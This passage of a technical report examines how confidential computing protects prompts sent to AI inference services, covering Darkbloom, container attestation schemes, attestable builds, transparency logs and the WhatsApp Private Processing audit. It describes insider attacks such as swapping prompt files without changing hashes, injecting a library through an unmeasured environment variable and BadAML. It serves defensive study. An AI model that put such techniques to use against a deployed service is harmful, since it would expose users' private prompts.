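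| Android phone | A key and the state of the phone at boot | App developer | No, although a protected virtual machine could hold a small model |
| Xeon or EPYC server with a data-centre GPU | A whole virtual machine and the GPU | Anyone with the reference values | Yes, against software attacks |

### Darkbloom: inference on strangers' Macs

Darkbloom tries to provide private AI on machines that have no TEE large enough for a model. Eigen Labs released it as a research preview in April 2026 and opened a public alpha in May. *Eigen's Darkbloom Turns Idle Macs Into a Private AI Network* (Christopher, 2026) reported that up to 250 Macs had been online at once and that the network had processed more than 600 million tokens in a month. The network offered Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

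Two machines handle each prompt in plaintext. The prompt first goes to the coordinator, a server that Eigen Labs runs on Google Cloud. The coordinator decrypts it to choose a Mac and bill the user, then encrypts it again with that Mac's public key. A program on the Mac decrypts the prompt, runs the model and sends the answer back encrypted. Darkbloom's current privacy page says this is "not end-to-end encryption between you and the provider" (the Mac), but its home page has described the coordinator as routing "traffic it cannot read". AI Beat (2026) made the same claim when it covered the launch.

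The coordinator runs in a confidential virtual machine, which should prevent Google from reading the prompts. But Eigen Labs chooses the software inside, and its *Project Darkbloom* acknowledges that users must still trust the coordinator. To reduce that trust, users would need attestation evidence from the coordinator, but the checks that Darkbloom documents cover only the Macs.

#### Keeping the owner out

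On the Mac, the program that runs the model uses macOS features to keep the machine's owner from inspecting or altering it. It has the kernel block debuggers, and Apple's Hardened Runtime prevents other programs from reading its memory or inserting code. It also turns off core dumps, the copies of memory that an operating system can save when a program crashes.

All of this depends on System Integrity Protection (SIP), which stops even an administrator from changing the core of macOS. With SIP off, an administrator can read a running program's memory. The owner can turn SIP off only by restarting the Mac, which ends the program and clears any prompts it was handling. But the owner could then start the program again with SIP still off and read new prompts, so the coordinator has to check each Mac's settings before sending it work.

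#### How the checks have changed

Darkbloom originally required owners to enrol their Macs in its device management system. According to Darkbloom's older documentation, the coordinator could then query macOS directly to find out whether SIP, Secure Boot and disk encryption were on. The coordinator also checked a certificate from Managed Device Attestation, a signature from a key in the Secure Enclave, and the hash of the provider program.

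Darkbloom has since stopped using device management and Managed Device Attestation. A new Mac must run macOS 27 and pass App Attest. Apple attests a key held by the signed provider app, and the coordinator checks a fresh assertion signed with that key. The hashes of the app's code and runtime must also match a build that Eigen Labs has approved. A Mac that passes these checks gets an authorization that expires and needs renewing. According to Darkbloom's *Trust levels*, the coordinator also sends a new challenge every five minutes to confirm that SIP and Secure Boot are still on, and stops sending work to a Mac whose settings have changed.

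Darkbloom's home page calls the hash check a "binary self-hash", which on its own would be as weak as any other self-report. A Secure Enclave signature wouldn't expose a false hash, because the Secure Enclave signs whatever data the program gives it. The SIP check now has a similar weakness. Device management used to get the SIP status from outside the provider program, but the current documentation lists it among the details "signed by the provider", so a modified program could falsely report that SIP was on.

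The security of the scheme therefore depends largely on App Attest, where Apple confirms that the key belongs to the genuine app. This is stronger evidence than a program's claim about itself. But Darkbloom relies heavily on a service that Apple presents as one signal among several for detecting fraud. An owner who gets past App Attest on Darkbloom can read strangers' prompts, which is more serious than cheating on a game's leaderboard.

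Users can also no longer repeat the check. The older documentation published each Mac's certificates and invited users to verify them against Apple's root key. The public records now contain only the coordinator's verdict on each Mac, without Apple's raw certificates or receipts. Darkbloom explains that the old certificates would have revealed serial numbers. The labels on each answer, which identify the Mac and its authorization, are likewise the coordinator's own statements. Only some answers also carry a signature from the Mac.

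#### Can the owner read the prompts?

In documentation online in July 2026, Darkbloom promised that the Mac's owner "cannot read what you sent" through any software. The current privacy page instead says that the checks reduce the risk but "do not make the Mac owner cryptographically unable to read the process".

That largely concedes the objection that macOS, rather than memory encryption, keeps the owner out. Control of the kernel is enough to read everything on a Darkbloom Mac, whereas the owner of a TDX server can control the host's kernel completely and still be unable to read the guest's memory, unless TDX itself has a flaw. An owner who found an unpatched flaw in the macOS kernel could collect prompts while the Mac kept passing its checks, because the app on disk and the security settings would be unchanged.

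Darkbloom's measures would probably still work against a curious owner with ordinary skills. Most Mac owners don't have a kernel exploit, and the memory chips in a recent Mac sit in the same package as the processor, where they are harder to tap than the removable modules in a server.

A determined owner could try to physically probe a machine kept at home. The older documentation compared this risk to that of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some Siri requests, but Apple keeps those servers in data centres. A Darkbloom owner also has little to lose if the network expels him. When Christopher looked at the leaderboard in May, the top earner had made about $6 in 30 days.

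Even if the owner never looks, the user has no proof of which model answered. Darkbloom's public records list the models that each Mac serves, but according to its documentation, attestation is "not proof of computation correctness". Attestation also doesn't certify what a Mac reports about its chip and memory. A user who receives an answer labelled Gemma 4 has Eigen Labs' word that an approved program on a genuine Mac produced it, but has to trust that program to identify the model correctly.

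## How does a container audit itself?

A processor measures a confidential virtual machine when it launches, but most of the software that matters to the user arrives later. The operator starts a general-purpose guest, which then downloads a container with the AI server inside. Someone may replace that container a week later without restarting the guest. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz et al., 2025) explains that the hardware evidence usually covers only the virtual firmware. At best it also covers the kernel, its command line (the settings it receives at start-up) and the initial RAM disk, a small set of files the kernel needs while starting. Two servers can therefore have identical launch measurements while one runs the approved AI server and the other runs a version that logs every prompt.

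To close this gap, the software measured at launch has to check or record whatever runs after it. This is easiest if the software author decides in advance everything that will run.

### One startup, traced

Tinfoil, the private AI company, takes this approach and publishes its boot chain. For each release, it writes a configuration file that lists the guest version, the container images and a hash that identifies the model weights. It puts the hash of this file on the kernel's command line. The launch measurement covers the command line, so it also fixes the contents of the file and, through them, the weights.

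A startup on an AMD server goes like this:

1. The hypervisor loads the virtual firmware, and the processor measures it before it runs.
2. The firmware loads the kernel and the initial RAM disk, which the launch measurement also covers. In the usual AMD method, called measured direct boot, the firmware's memory already contains their hashes, and the firmware checks the files against them.
3. The boot code hashes the configuration file on the disk and compares the result with the hash on the command line.
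4. The kernel mounts the volume that holds the model weights and checks it against the hash in the configuration file.
5. The AI server starts in its container, with the settings from the configuration file. A second program starts alongside it to receive encrypted connections and hand out the evidence.

If the server has GPUs, the boot code also checks their evidence and stops the startup if any GPU is not in confidential mode. A user who has verified the processor's evidence therefore knows that the GPUs passed, because the measured boot code would not have continued otherwise.

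The check in step 4 uses dm-verity, part of the Linux kernel. Whoever prepares the volume divides it into blocks, hashes each block, hashes those hashes in groups, and repeats this until a single root hash is left. When a program reads a block, the kernel hashes it and recalculates the path up to the root. If the result differs from the approved root hash, the read fails. The kernel can thus check a volume of hundreds of gigabytes without reading all of it at startup.

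The guest mounts its system and model disks read-only and keeps temporary files in memory, so they disappear on restart. Tinfoil makes one exception by letting customers who run their own containers attach a writable volume, encrypted with a key they hold. The measurement doesn't cover this volume, and the guest can't detect if the operator replaces it with an older copy.

When someone uses Tinfoil's AI service, their app normally verifies only a router, which runs in its own confidential virtual machine. The router verifies the machine that runs the model before forwarding the prompt. The router's program contains the list of approved software for each model, so Tinfoil can't change the list without changing the router's measurement.

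### Three changes to the startup

Suppose the operator wants to swap the weights file for a cheaper one. If he replaces only the volume, the root hash is wrong and the guest rejects it. If he also edits the configuration file to approve the new volume, the file no longer matches the hash on the command line. If he changes the command line too, the guest starts, but its launch measurement is different and the user's app rejects it. Only this last attempt shows up in the evidence, because in the other two the guest stops before serving the model.

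Next, suppose he adds an environment variable, a named setting that a program reads when it starts. One extra variable could make an AI server log its prompts. Tinfoil's containers take their settings from the configuration file, so he would have to add the variable there, which would again change the launch measurement.

The third change is code downloaded after boot. An approved AI server might fetch a plug-in from the internet and run it from the temporary files in memory. No hash in the configuration file covers the plug-in, and the launch measurement stays the same, so the evidence doesn't show that the plug-in ran. The same is true if an attacker exploits a bug in the server to run downloaded code. The user has to trust that the approved software doesn't download code and has no such bug.

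### Containers that Kubernetes adds later

Tinfoil can list everything beforehand because it controls its own releases. Many companies instead let Kubernetes choose containers and start, replace and move them. Kulke (2025), in *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes*, warns that Kubernetes "can and will" adjust the specification a user submits, for example by adding environment variables. Galanou and colleagues add that it can insert extra containers without the owner's knowledge.

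The Confidential Containers project gives each pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes manages as a unit, its own confidential virtual machine. An agent inside the virtual machine receives requests from the host, such as to pull an image or run a command. Normally the host downloads and unpacks images, which lets its operator read them. The project moved this work into the virtual machine (Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum, 2024, *Confidential Containers Self-assessment*), but the host still decides what to request.

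#### Recording each image

One way to cover a late container is to extend a runtime register with its digest, a hash of the image. In 2024 a contributor to the project, arronwy, submitted code that extends the register with an image's full name and digest whenever the guest pulls one. The feature was off by default. According to Confidential Containers' *Runtime Attestation*, the agent also keeps a log of such events, and the verifier compares it with the hardware evidence. On TDX the events usually go into RTMR3. The feature doesn't work on some platforms because they have no suitable register.

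Recording an image does not stop it from running. A verifier that checked the guest on Monday won't detect an image pulled on Tuesday unless it requests new evidence.

#### Refusing unlisted containers

An execution policy is a list of the requests that the agent may accept from the host. Edgeless Systems' *Policies* describes how this works in Contrast, the company's software for confidential containers. A tool on the owner's computer reads the Kubernetes specification and writes a policy listing each image's digest, permitted command and permitted environment variables. The agent rejects images with any other digest, variables that are not on the list, and requests to run additional commands inside a container.

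The policy has to reach the guest through the host, which might tamper with it. When the host creates the guest, it supplies a hash of the policy document, which the processor includes in the signed evidence, in the MRCONFIGID field on TDX or HOSTDATA on AMD. Before the agent starts, measured code in the guest checks the document against the hash. If the host supplies a laxer policy with the approved hash, the guest rejects the policy. If the host supplies the laxer policy with its own hash, the guest starts, but the hash in the evidence doesn't match an approved one, so the verifier withholds the certificate that the container needs to join the deployment.

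Edgeless Systems lists the remaining gaps in Contrast's policies. The host can omit an expected environment variable, start the containers in any order, or leave some out, which could matter if a missing container holds the safety filter. Contrast also checks the integrity of only the container's root volume, and settings often arrive on other volumes.

A policy also protects nothing if it allows everything. Red Hat describes its own product's default policy as "permissive" in *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo*. To tighten it, the person deploying the container has to disable running new commands, reading the container's output and replacing the policy. Nvidia likewise states in its documentation that complete attestation has to cover the operations the host may request inside the guest. A user who sees a policy hash in the evidence still needs to know what the policy permits.

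Strict policies are harder to maintain. Every security patch to a container changes its digest, so the owner needs a new policy and the verifier needs a new hash. Kulke notes that the policies in Confidential Containers could not express rules about order, such as requiring one container to finish before another starts. The project also has to watch for new types of request in the agent, because each could give the host another way in. Kulke considers policies a workable remedy but "maybe not fully adequate".

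### A running log of files

An execution policy controls what the host asks for, but an approved container can still download a program and run it without asking the host. To catch this, the kernel has to keep a record, which Linux does with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation* (Ferro, Bravi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. When a program opens or runs a file, IMA hashes the file before the program can access its contents. It then logs the hash and the file's path and extends a TPM register, typically register 10. The administrator chooses which kinds of file IMA covers.

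The log begins with a summary of the boot measurements. In Ferro and colleagues' example, the first program, /bin/init, comes next, followed by the software libraries it loads. Programs start in a slightly different order each time, so the verifier can't compare the final register value with a reference value. Instead, it replays the log and compares the individual hashes with those of approved files. New entries may arrive after the TPM has signed the register, so the verifier replays entries until the calculated value matches the signed one, according to the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log*.

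The three changes have different results under each design:

| Change | Tinfoil's configuration file | Contrast's execution policy | IMA-style log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped file | The guest rejects it, or the launch measurement changes | The agent refuses a changed image but doesn't check other volumes | A new hash appears when a program opens the file, if the log covers that kind of file |
| Unlisted environment variable | The launch measurement changes | The agent refuses it | Usually nothing appears, because a variable is not a file |
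| Code downloaded after boot | Nothing appears | Nothing appears if the approved application fetches it | A new hash appears if the code runs from a file |

IMA was designed for a computer with one owner, and it keeps a single log for the whole kernel. If several customers run containers on the same kernel, each of them has to see everyone's entries to replay the log. A TPM typically has only 24 registers, too few for each container to have its own. Ferro and colleagues instead keep a separate log for each container and link all the logs to the one TPM. Galanou and colleagues put a recorder inside the confidential virtual machine that labels events by container. A measured program then signs only the part that a particular verifier asks for.

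### SEED: evidence every second

*SEED*, by Jarkas, Ko and colleagues (2026), combines several of these ideas in a research system for AMD SEV-SNP. The container's owner runs a checking service on a machine they control. This service has the cloud company start a small guest with no container in it. The guest includes a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip, which runs at a higher privilege level than the guest's kernel. The service sends the encrypted container image only after checking the AMD-signed report, which is tied to both the virtual TPM's key and the current connection.

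After that, the kernel hashes every file before executing it. It logs the container's identifier, the file's path and the hash, and extends a register reserved for that container. If the owner has supplied a list of approved hashes, the kernel blocks any file whose hash isn't on it. Every second by default, the virtual TPM signs the changed registers together with a nonce from the verifier. The guest then sends the verifier the signature and the new log entries. Jarkas and colleagues estimate that the verifier receives 200 to 500 hashes for one container, compared with 10,000 to 50,000 for an entire system.

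SEED's trusted software takes up 22 MB, compared with 690 MB for an ordinary Ubuntu guest. Much of the reduction comes from removing features that a single-customer machine doesn't need and from building the container software into the kernel. As a result, a bug in the container software is now a bug in the kernel, which does the hashing. SEED also leaves out seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux, which normally limit what a compromised program can do, so an attacker who takes over the AI server inside SEED would face fewer obstacles to reaching the kernel.

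#### The security evaluation

Jarkas and colleagues say that they evaluated SEED against 11 attack vectors from their own earlier survey and that it "blocks or confines" every exploit still possible under Gramine-TDX, a system that runs one application in a TDX guest. Their comparison lists ten attacks, which cover nine of the 11 vectors. They rate SEED as blocking eight and confining two, and Gramine-TDX as blocking four, confining two and leaving four open. They rate Gramine-TDX higher on the two attacks that SEED only confines, misuse of Kubernetes settings and exploitation of kernel components. SEED needs more of the kernel because its containers communicate over a network.

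The paper bases these ratings on reasoning about the two designs and reports no attempt to carry out the attacks. Some are also generous. SEED gets credit for blocking an attacker who gradually corrupts files in a running container because the checking service detects the change in under a second, but a malicious program could send a prompt elsewhere in that time. The kernel would stop the program from running if the owner had supplied a list of approved hashes, but the list is optional.

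SEED may not be ready for a large AI server either. The tests ran on a cloud machine with four virtual processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and the largest language model tested was BERT Large, which is tiny by current standards. SEED was the fastest of five container systems when running the NGINX web server, but with Apache it reached only about half the speed of the fastest system. In a general benchmark, the tests of system calls, file copying and process creation failed on SEED.

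### How much belongs inside the TEE?

SCONE, which Arnautov and colleagues presented in 2016, was an early attempt to combine containers with TEEs. It put a container's application into an SGX enclave with a modified C standard library and left the operating system and container software outside, which kept the trusted computing base small. But an enclave can't read a file or open a connection by itself, so the application had to rely on the host's kernel and handle whatever it returned. The SGX measurement is also fixed at launch, which makes it hard to fetch a new container image later.

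Confidential Containers puts much more inside the trusted execution environment, which holds a guest kernel, the agent and all the containers of a pod. Ordinary container images can then run unchanged, and the guest can fetch them after attestation. Nvidia's *Release Notes* announce general availability of a reference architecture for running AI on GPUs in confidential containers. Red Hat now supports confidential containers on customers' own servers, though support for Nvidia's GPUs is still in preview.

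The larger trusted computing base contains more code that could go wrong, and the containers in a pod share one TEE. *Arca* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead places a separate TEE inside each container. The TEE runs only the sensitive application, and the software that manages the containers stays outside. If an attacker takes over one application, the others are still protected by their own TEEs. Arca's evidence includes a hash that combines the verifier's nonce, the application's public key and the hash of the container image. Like any report data, this hash is only as reliable as the measured code that supplies it.

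On TDX, Arca was faster than Confidential Containers in most parts of a standard benchmark, especially when switching between tasks. On AMD, the two were almost equal. Lu and colleagues ran the AMD tests on an EPYC 7401, which is older than the first EPYC series with SEV-SNP attestation, so those results are weak evidence of Arca's performance under SEV-SNP. They also describe Arca's trusted computing base as the application alone, which is too optimistic for TDX and AMD because each TEE still contains firmware and a Linux kernel. Arca removes the container software from the TEE, but the guest kernel can still read the application's memory.

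### What testing has found

Both approaches have had serious flaws in practice. In *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three systems that run applications in SGX enclaves (Gramine, Occlum and Mystikos) as well as Confidential Containers. One part of their tool makes requests from inside the TEE, while the other part, on the host, records what arrives and sends back manipulated answers. They found twelve new bugs, and three of the vulnerabilities they reported received entries in the public CVE database.

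Several flaws allowed Iago attacks, in which a malicious host returns false results to a protected program's requests. Confidential Containers was vulnerable to a variant through a network driver in the guest kernel. The driver accepted a length from the host without checking it, which could corrupt the guest's memory and might let the host run its own code there. Occlum let a program gain write access to files that should have been read-only.

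Storage was another weak point. Gramine and Occlum encrypted their files, but the host could save an intermediate version of a file and put it back later. In one example, the host restores a settings file for the Redis database that is genuine and correctly encrypted but incomplete, without the line that requires a password.

In Confidential Containers, the guest did not check the volumes that the host attached, so a malicious host could mount the container's storage, see the decrypted files and change them. Liu and colleagues recommend that the agent verify volumes and that its policy cover them. Edgeless Systems still lists the lack of volume verification as a gap in Contrast. Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier attack in which a malicious container read the memory of another container in the same pod, which supports Arca's decision to give each container its own TEE.

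The tests used version 0.11 of Confidential Containers, and the project has changed since. For example, the project warned in early release notes that it didn't measure environment variables, which policies can now cover. But none of these attacks needed to change a measurement. A hash identifies a particular build of the software, including its bugs, so a vulnerable container produces the same correct evidence before and during an attack.

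### What a self-audit misses

Software can change after it is checked but before it is used. Suppose a startup program hashes a weights file on the host's disk, finds the approved hash, and then lets the AI server read the file again. The host controls the disk, so it can provide the genuine file for the first read and a different one for the second. Tinfoil avoids this by using dm-verity, which checks each block every time the kernel reads it from the disk. Another solution is to copy the file into protected memory, then hash and use that copy.

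SEED addresses the same problem for programs by hashing each file as part of the request to execute it. Jarkas and colleagues conclude that there is "no temporal window for running unmeasured code". Their conclusion holds for code that passes through the kernel's checks, but not for code that an attacker injects into a running program.

A compromised kernel is a more serious problem, because every runtime log depends on the kernel to report what happens. An attacker who takes control of an approved kernel after boot can run a new program without hashing it, and the TPM then signs the unchanged register value with a fresh nonce. SEED protects its registers from the guest's kernel, so the attacker can't erase entries made before the attack. The attacker can still suppress new entries, contrary to what Jarkas and colleagues argue, because the kernel sends the hashes to the virtual TPM and a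 compromised kernel can stop sending them.

File hashes also miss changes in memory. An attacker who exploits a bug in the AI server may alter its code or data without changing a file. If the server lets an administrator change the system prompt while it is running, the model will also get different instructions although every file is the same. A log that covers only executable files can miss a script, because the program that runs is the approved interpreter and the script is just a file it reads.

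AI servers are particularly exposed to these problems because they may run for weeks. Kulke says AI inference needs continuous measurement to catch gradual changes, and lists this as an open challenge for Confidential Containers. Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum state that a TEE does not protect data from an attacker who is already inside it, for instance through an unpatched vulnerability in a container image. Restarting the guest from read-only disks removes code an attacker has injected into memory, but the vulnerability remains until the software author publishes a new version with a new measurement.

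## Does a matching measurement show that the code does what it should?

A server's evidence can pass every check, and its measurement can match the reference value, without showing that the server will treat a prompt as promised. The user still has to assume that the approved binary (the compiled file that the processor executes) is running, that this binary came from the published source code, and that the source code does what its author claims. The hardware's signature helps to identify the binary, but it doesn't show where the binary came from or what it does.

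Meta's Private Processing, which provides AI features such as message summaries in WhatsApp, depends on all three assumptions. Meta runs the models in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs, aiming to hide messages even from its own engineers. Before the launch, it hired the security company Trail of Bits to test the system. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reported 28 problems, including eight high-severity ones. Meta fixed 16, partly fixed four and left eight minor ones open. Several of the 28 would have let an insider misuse the system while the app still received a correct measurement.

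### From the hash to the binary

A matching hash is strong evidence as long as it covers the right things. Meta's hash for folders of model weights and prompts left out the file names. Meta hashed each file's contents, sorted the results by file name, and hashed the sorted list.

Hess and colleagues describe a folder with two files, a prompt for summarizing long conversations and a prompt for short ones. An employee could rename the first file "ignored" and give its old name to the second. The contents stay in the same order, so the hash is unchanged, but the server now uses the prompt for short conversations on long ones. Meta did not fix this, replying that these folders cannot contain code that would run in the virtual machine. That reply is weak for prompts, because a prompt can change a model's answers without containing code.

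A hash also keeps matching after someone finds a flaw in the software. At the time of the audit, WhatsApp accepted approved images of any age, so an insider could have restarted a version with a known vulnerability and sent users to it. Approvals now expire, after three weeks for virtual machine images. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) also describes a list of withdrawn versions, which Meta publishes every three hours and the app checks when connecting.

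### From the binary to the source code

People can read source code, but binaries are very hard to inspect. In 2020 attackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, which makes network management software, and inserted a backdoor into its updates without changing the source code in the company's repository. Measuring the software would not have exposed the backdoor, because SolarWinds distributed the tampered binary as the approved one.

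One remedy is a reproducible build, a build process that always turns the same source into the same binary, bit for bit. Anyone with the source can then compile it and compare hashes. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is hard. Timestamps, folder names and the order in which a computer lists its files can end up in the binary. Some builds sign an intermediate file, and most secure signatures include a random number, so the result differs every time. Every library the program uses has to be reproducible too. Debian, a large Linux distribution, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image, and 2.0% of the packages in its 2023 release still weren't reproducible. Users benefit only if independent people rebuild the software and compare the results.

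Signed build provenance takes less work. The service that compiles the software signs a statement of which source and which steps produced the binary. SLSA, an industry framework for software supply chains, requires a statement at level 1, a signature from a hosted build service at level 2, and hardening of that service against tampering at level 3. A signed statement lets users detect whether the binary was swapped after the build. But they have to trust the build service, and an attacker who controls it, as attackers did at SolarWinds, could have it sign a false statement.

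### Compiling inside a TEE

Hugenroth and colleagues propose to replace trust in the build service with hardware evidence. In their attestable builds, the compiler itself runs in a TEE:

1. The build service starts a fresh TEE from a public machine image, which the hardware measures.
2. A small observer program in the TEE opens a sandbox, a restricted environment for the build.
3. The sandbox downloads the source and gives the observer its commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code and build instructions. The observer accepts only one commit hash, before any of the project's own code has run.
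4. The build runs. Build scripts can execute any command, so the observer no longer trusts the sandbox.
5. The sandbox reports the hash of the finished binary. The observer then obtains signed evidence that contains the image's measurement, the commit hash and the binary's hash.
6. The service publishes the evidence in a public log and destroys the TEE.

After downloading the binary, a user hashes it and compares the result with the evidence. A malicious build script could report a false hash in step 5, but that hash wouldn't match the hash of the user's file.

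The prototype runs on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE technology. Hugenroth and colleagues used it to build eleven pieces of software, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that nobody had made reproducible. Building them all took 1 hour 22 minutes in a sandbox on an ordinary server and 1 hour 34 minutes in the TEE, which is 14% longer. Starting the TEE took another 42 seconds on average, but a build service could avoid this delay by keeping some TEEs ready. A stricter sandbox raised the total to 2 hours 14 minutes, 62% longer than on the ordinary server. Some small programs compiled faster in the TEE, probably because it keeps all its files in memory. Projects typically had to change fewer than ten lines of their build configuration, so for most of them this would be much less work than becoming reproducible.

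Hugenroth and colleagues also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on security protocols. It found attacks only when the user skipped a check. They assumed that the TEE and the log are trustworthy, so the model doesn't cover an attacker who can forge hardware evidence.

The user must also trust the machine image and the tools in it. Ken Thompson warned in 1984 that a malicious compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, even if all the source code is clean. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore want the first image to come from a reproducible build that starts from as little existing software as possible. They also suggest running the same reproducible build in TEEs from several chip makers. If the results match, the binary is correct as long as at least one of the chip makers is trustworthy.

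An attestable build records which source code was compiled, but not whether that code is safe. In 2024 developers discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools common on Linux. The attacker had added a malicious file to the release archive but not to the public repository. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that an attestable build would have forced the attacker to put this file in the repository, where others could see it. But they also cite XZ as an example of a backdoor hidden in a repository's own files, and an attestable build would have compiled those files faithfully.

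### Firmware that customers can hash but not rebuild

The gap between binary and source matters most for the virtual firmware, because it runs first and may check everything that loads later. Cloud operators often supply this firmware themselves. A customer can download the file that Google publishes for its confidential virtual machines, hash it and confirm that a guest started from it. But with the file alone, the customer can't rebuild the firmware from source or see how it behaves.

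When Hess and colleagues audited Private Processing, its firmware was a build of OVMF, an open-source project, that someone at Meta had compiled by hand and stored on an internal server. They describe how a Meta developer with access to that server could have replaced the build with one that compared only the first 4 bytes of the kernel's hash instead of all 32. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker with an ordinary computer could try variations of a malicious file until one passed, which would be infeasible if all 32 bytes were compared.

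The altered firmware would have behaved normally in tests. Meta would have approved its measurement along with a legitimate update, and every later startup check would have been worthless. Hess and colleagues thought even Meta's security engineers would probably never have noticed.

Meta has since switched to a bootloader based on an open-source Google project. The company now compiles each part of an image from recorded source code or checks it against a recorded list of hashes. This makes it harder for a single employee to insert something unnoticed, but outsiders still could not reproduce a complete image as of the last fix review.

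Attestable builds could help when a company wants to keep its firmware's source code secret. An auditor could read the source under a confidentiality agreement and publish the commit hash, and the evidence from the build would link that commit to the binary. Customers would have to trust the auditor's judgement, but not the company's word that it had compiled the code the auditor read.

### Putting every release on record

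Even with a perfect link between binary and source, someone has to read the source. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues argue that users can't do this before they rely on a service. Reviewers still find critical vulnerabilities in code that has been in use for many years. Cloud services also change, commonly every week, and some updates fix vulnerabilities that attackers could already be exploiting, so those fixes would arrive too late if everyone had to review them first.

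Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues therefore aim for accountability instead of prior approval. They propose a code transparency service, which keeps a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. A software author signs a claim, for example that a certain hash is the latest version of its AI server, and submits it. The service checks the claim against its policies, adds it to the log and returns a receipt. A policy might require a build inside a TEE, or a copy of the build materials in storage that the author doesn't control. Before sending a prompt, the user's app checks the receipt together with the hardware evidence.

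The app can do this without downloading the log. The service combines the entries' hashes into a single root hash, as dm-verity does for disk blocks, and signs the root. This structure is called a Merkle tree. For four entries with hashes h1 to h4,

root = H( H(h1 || h2) || H(h3 || h4) )

The receipt for the first entry contains h2, H(h3 || h4) and the signed root. The app calculates h1 from the claim, combines it with h2 and H(h3 || h4), and compares the result with the root. For a log with a million entries, a receipt needs only about 20 hashes.

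The log mainly defends against a secret version made for one target. Suppose an authority orders a company to copy one user's prompts. The company signs a modified server as if it were a routine security update, the TEE measures it correctly, and the user notices no difference in the answers. If the app requires a receipt from the log, the company has to put the modified version in the public log, where an auditor may find it and can prove who approved it.

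By then the company may have read the prompts. The log deters misuse but doesn't prevent it, and it works only if auditors check it and can still obtain the code, since the log may hold only hashes. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully solve the problem. Their prototype registered 1,550 claims per second, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. It ran in SGX enclaves, so its code needs the same scrutiny as that of any other attested service, and they record that code in the log too.

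WhatsApp uses a simpler arrangement. The internet company Cloudflare keeps the log, and the app refuses to connect unless Cloudflare has signed the server's measurement. Meta notes that this is a simple log rather than a Merkle tree. The app therefore relies on Cloudflare to record every measurement it signs. Hess and colleagues objected that this depends on a single party being honest. Meta replied that an attack would require two companies to collude, and promised cryptographic checks in a future version.

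Hess and colleagues also found that the app accepted entries from any of Meta's logs, including test logs that nobody monitored. An engineer could have registered a malicious image there and received a valid proof. Meta fixed this by limiting the app to a set of trusted logs.

A log entry is also of little use until researchers can examine the software behind it. Meta releases its binaries to eligible researchers, but may withhold one, typically for up to 90 days, if the binary contains a security fix that another company hasn't announced yet. Virtual machine images expire within weeks, so a withheld image could expire before anyone outside Meta has seen it.

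### What a review can establish

A review can find flaws and confirm particular properties. Hess and colleagues, for example, confirmed that WhatsApp refuses to connect to a server whose evidence shows tampering, and found no sign that Meta could see or keep user data during processing. But failing to find a problem in a limited time is weaker evidence than proving there isn't one. Six consultants had four weeks, while Meta was still developing the system. They did not examine the firmware and drivers from AMD and Nvidia, or fully analyse the open-source software that ran the models. heise online's *Writing Help* reports another 21 problems from a separate audit by the security company NCC Group.

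A review also applies only to the version the reviewers saw. Meta releases a new base image about once a week, each with a new measurement. A user who reads that auditors have checked Private Processing would need to know how today's version differs from the audited one.

Closed-source components are harder to check because a reviewer without the source has to work from machine code, where changing a single instruction can be enough to create a backdoor. Model files can pose a similar problem. At the time of the audit, Private Processing loaded its weights from pickle files, a Python format that can contain programs as well as data, so an insider could have hidden code in the weights. Only reviewers under a confidentiality agreement would have had a chance to find it. Meta has since moved to software that doesn't load models from pickle files.

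Meta keeps its models and system prompts private. It logs their hashes, so it can't replace a prompt without registering a new entry, but the public can't read the prompt's instructions.

### When something was never measured

A server can misbehave because of an input that nobody hashed, even if all the hashes are right and the source code is sound. When a Private Processing virtual machine started, the host gave it an unmeasured disk containing settings, certificates and log proofs. One file on the disk set environment variables for a program that ran during startup, and Linux has a variable that makes a program load an extra library before its own code. An engineer with access to the host could have put a malicious library on the disk and named it in that variable. The library would have run with full privileges and could have replaced the AI service with a copy that logged every message,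 without any visible change in the attestation evidence.

Meta fixed this by restricting the input rather than measuring the disk. The virtual machine now accepts only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 characters and no unusual symbols. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) draws the general rule that a TEE must either measure an input or treat it as hostile. Some inputs must be treated as hostile because the launch measurement can't cover them. The list of withdrawn versions, for example, changes while the machine is running.

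Checking an untrusted input helps only if the system acts on a failed check. Private Processing was supposed to compare its model files with the log before starting. When Trail of Bits altered a file, the check failed and printed an error, but the AI service started anyway. Meta fixed this too. Trail of Bits thinks that tests with deliberately wrong inputs would have caught many of the problems, and expects other TEE systems to have similar ones.

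#### BadAML

ACPI tables are an unmeasured input that affects far more than WhatsApp. A host gives these tables to each virtual machine to describe the hardware to its operating system. Some contain small programs in a language called AML, which the virtual machine's kernel runs as it starts. These programs can read and write any address in the virtual machine's memory.

In *BadAML*, Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues (2025) used such a program to run their own code in confidential virtual machines with Linux and with Windows. Memory encryption doesn't stop the attack, because the guest's own kernel runs the program and the processor decrypts memory for the guest. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the attack also leaves the launch measurement unchanged, because the tables aren't part of the guest's initial memory. Hess and colleagues confirmed the weakness in Private Processing by having a table write a harmless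 test value into the guest's memory.

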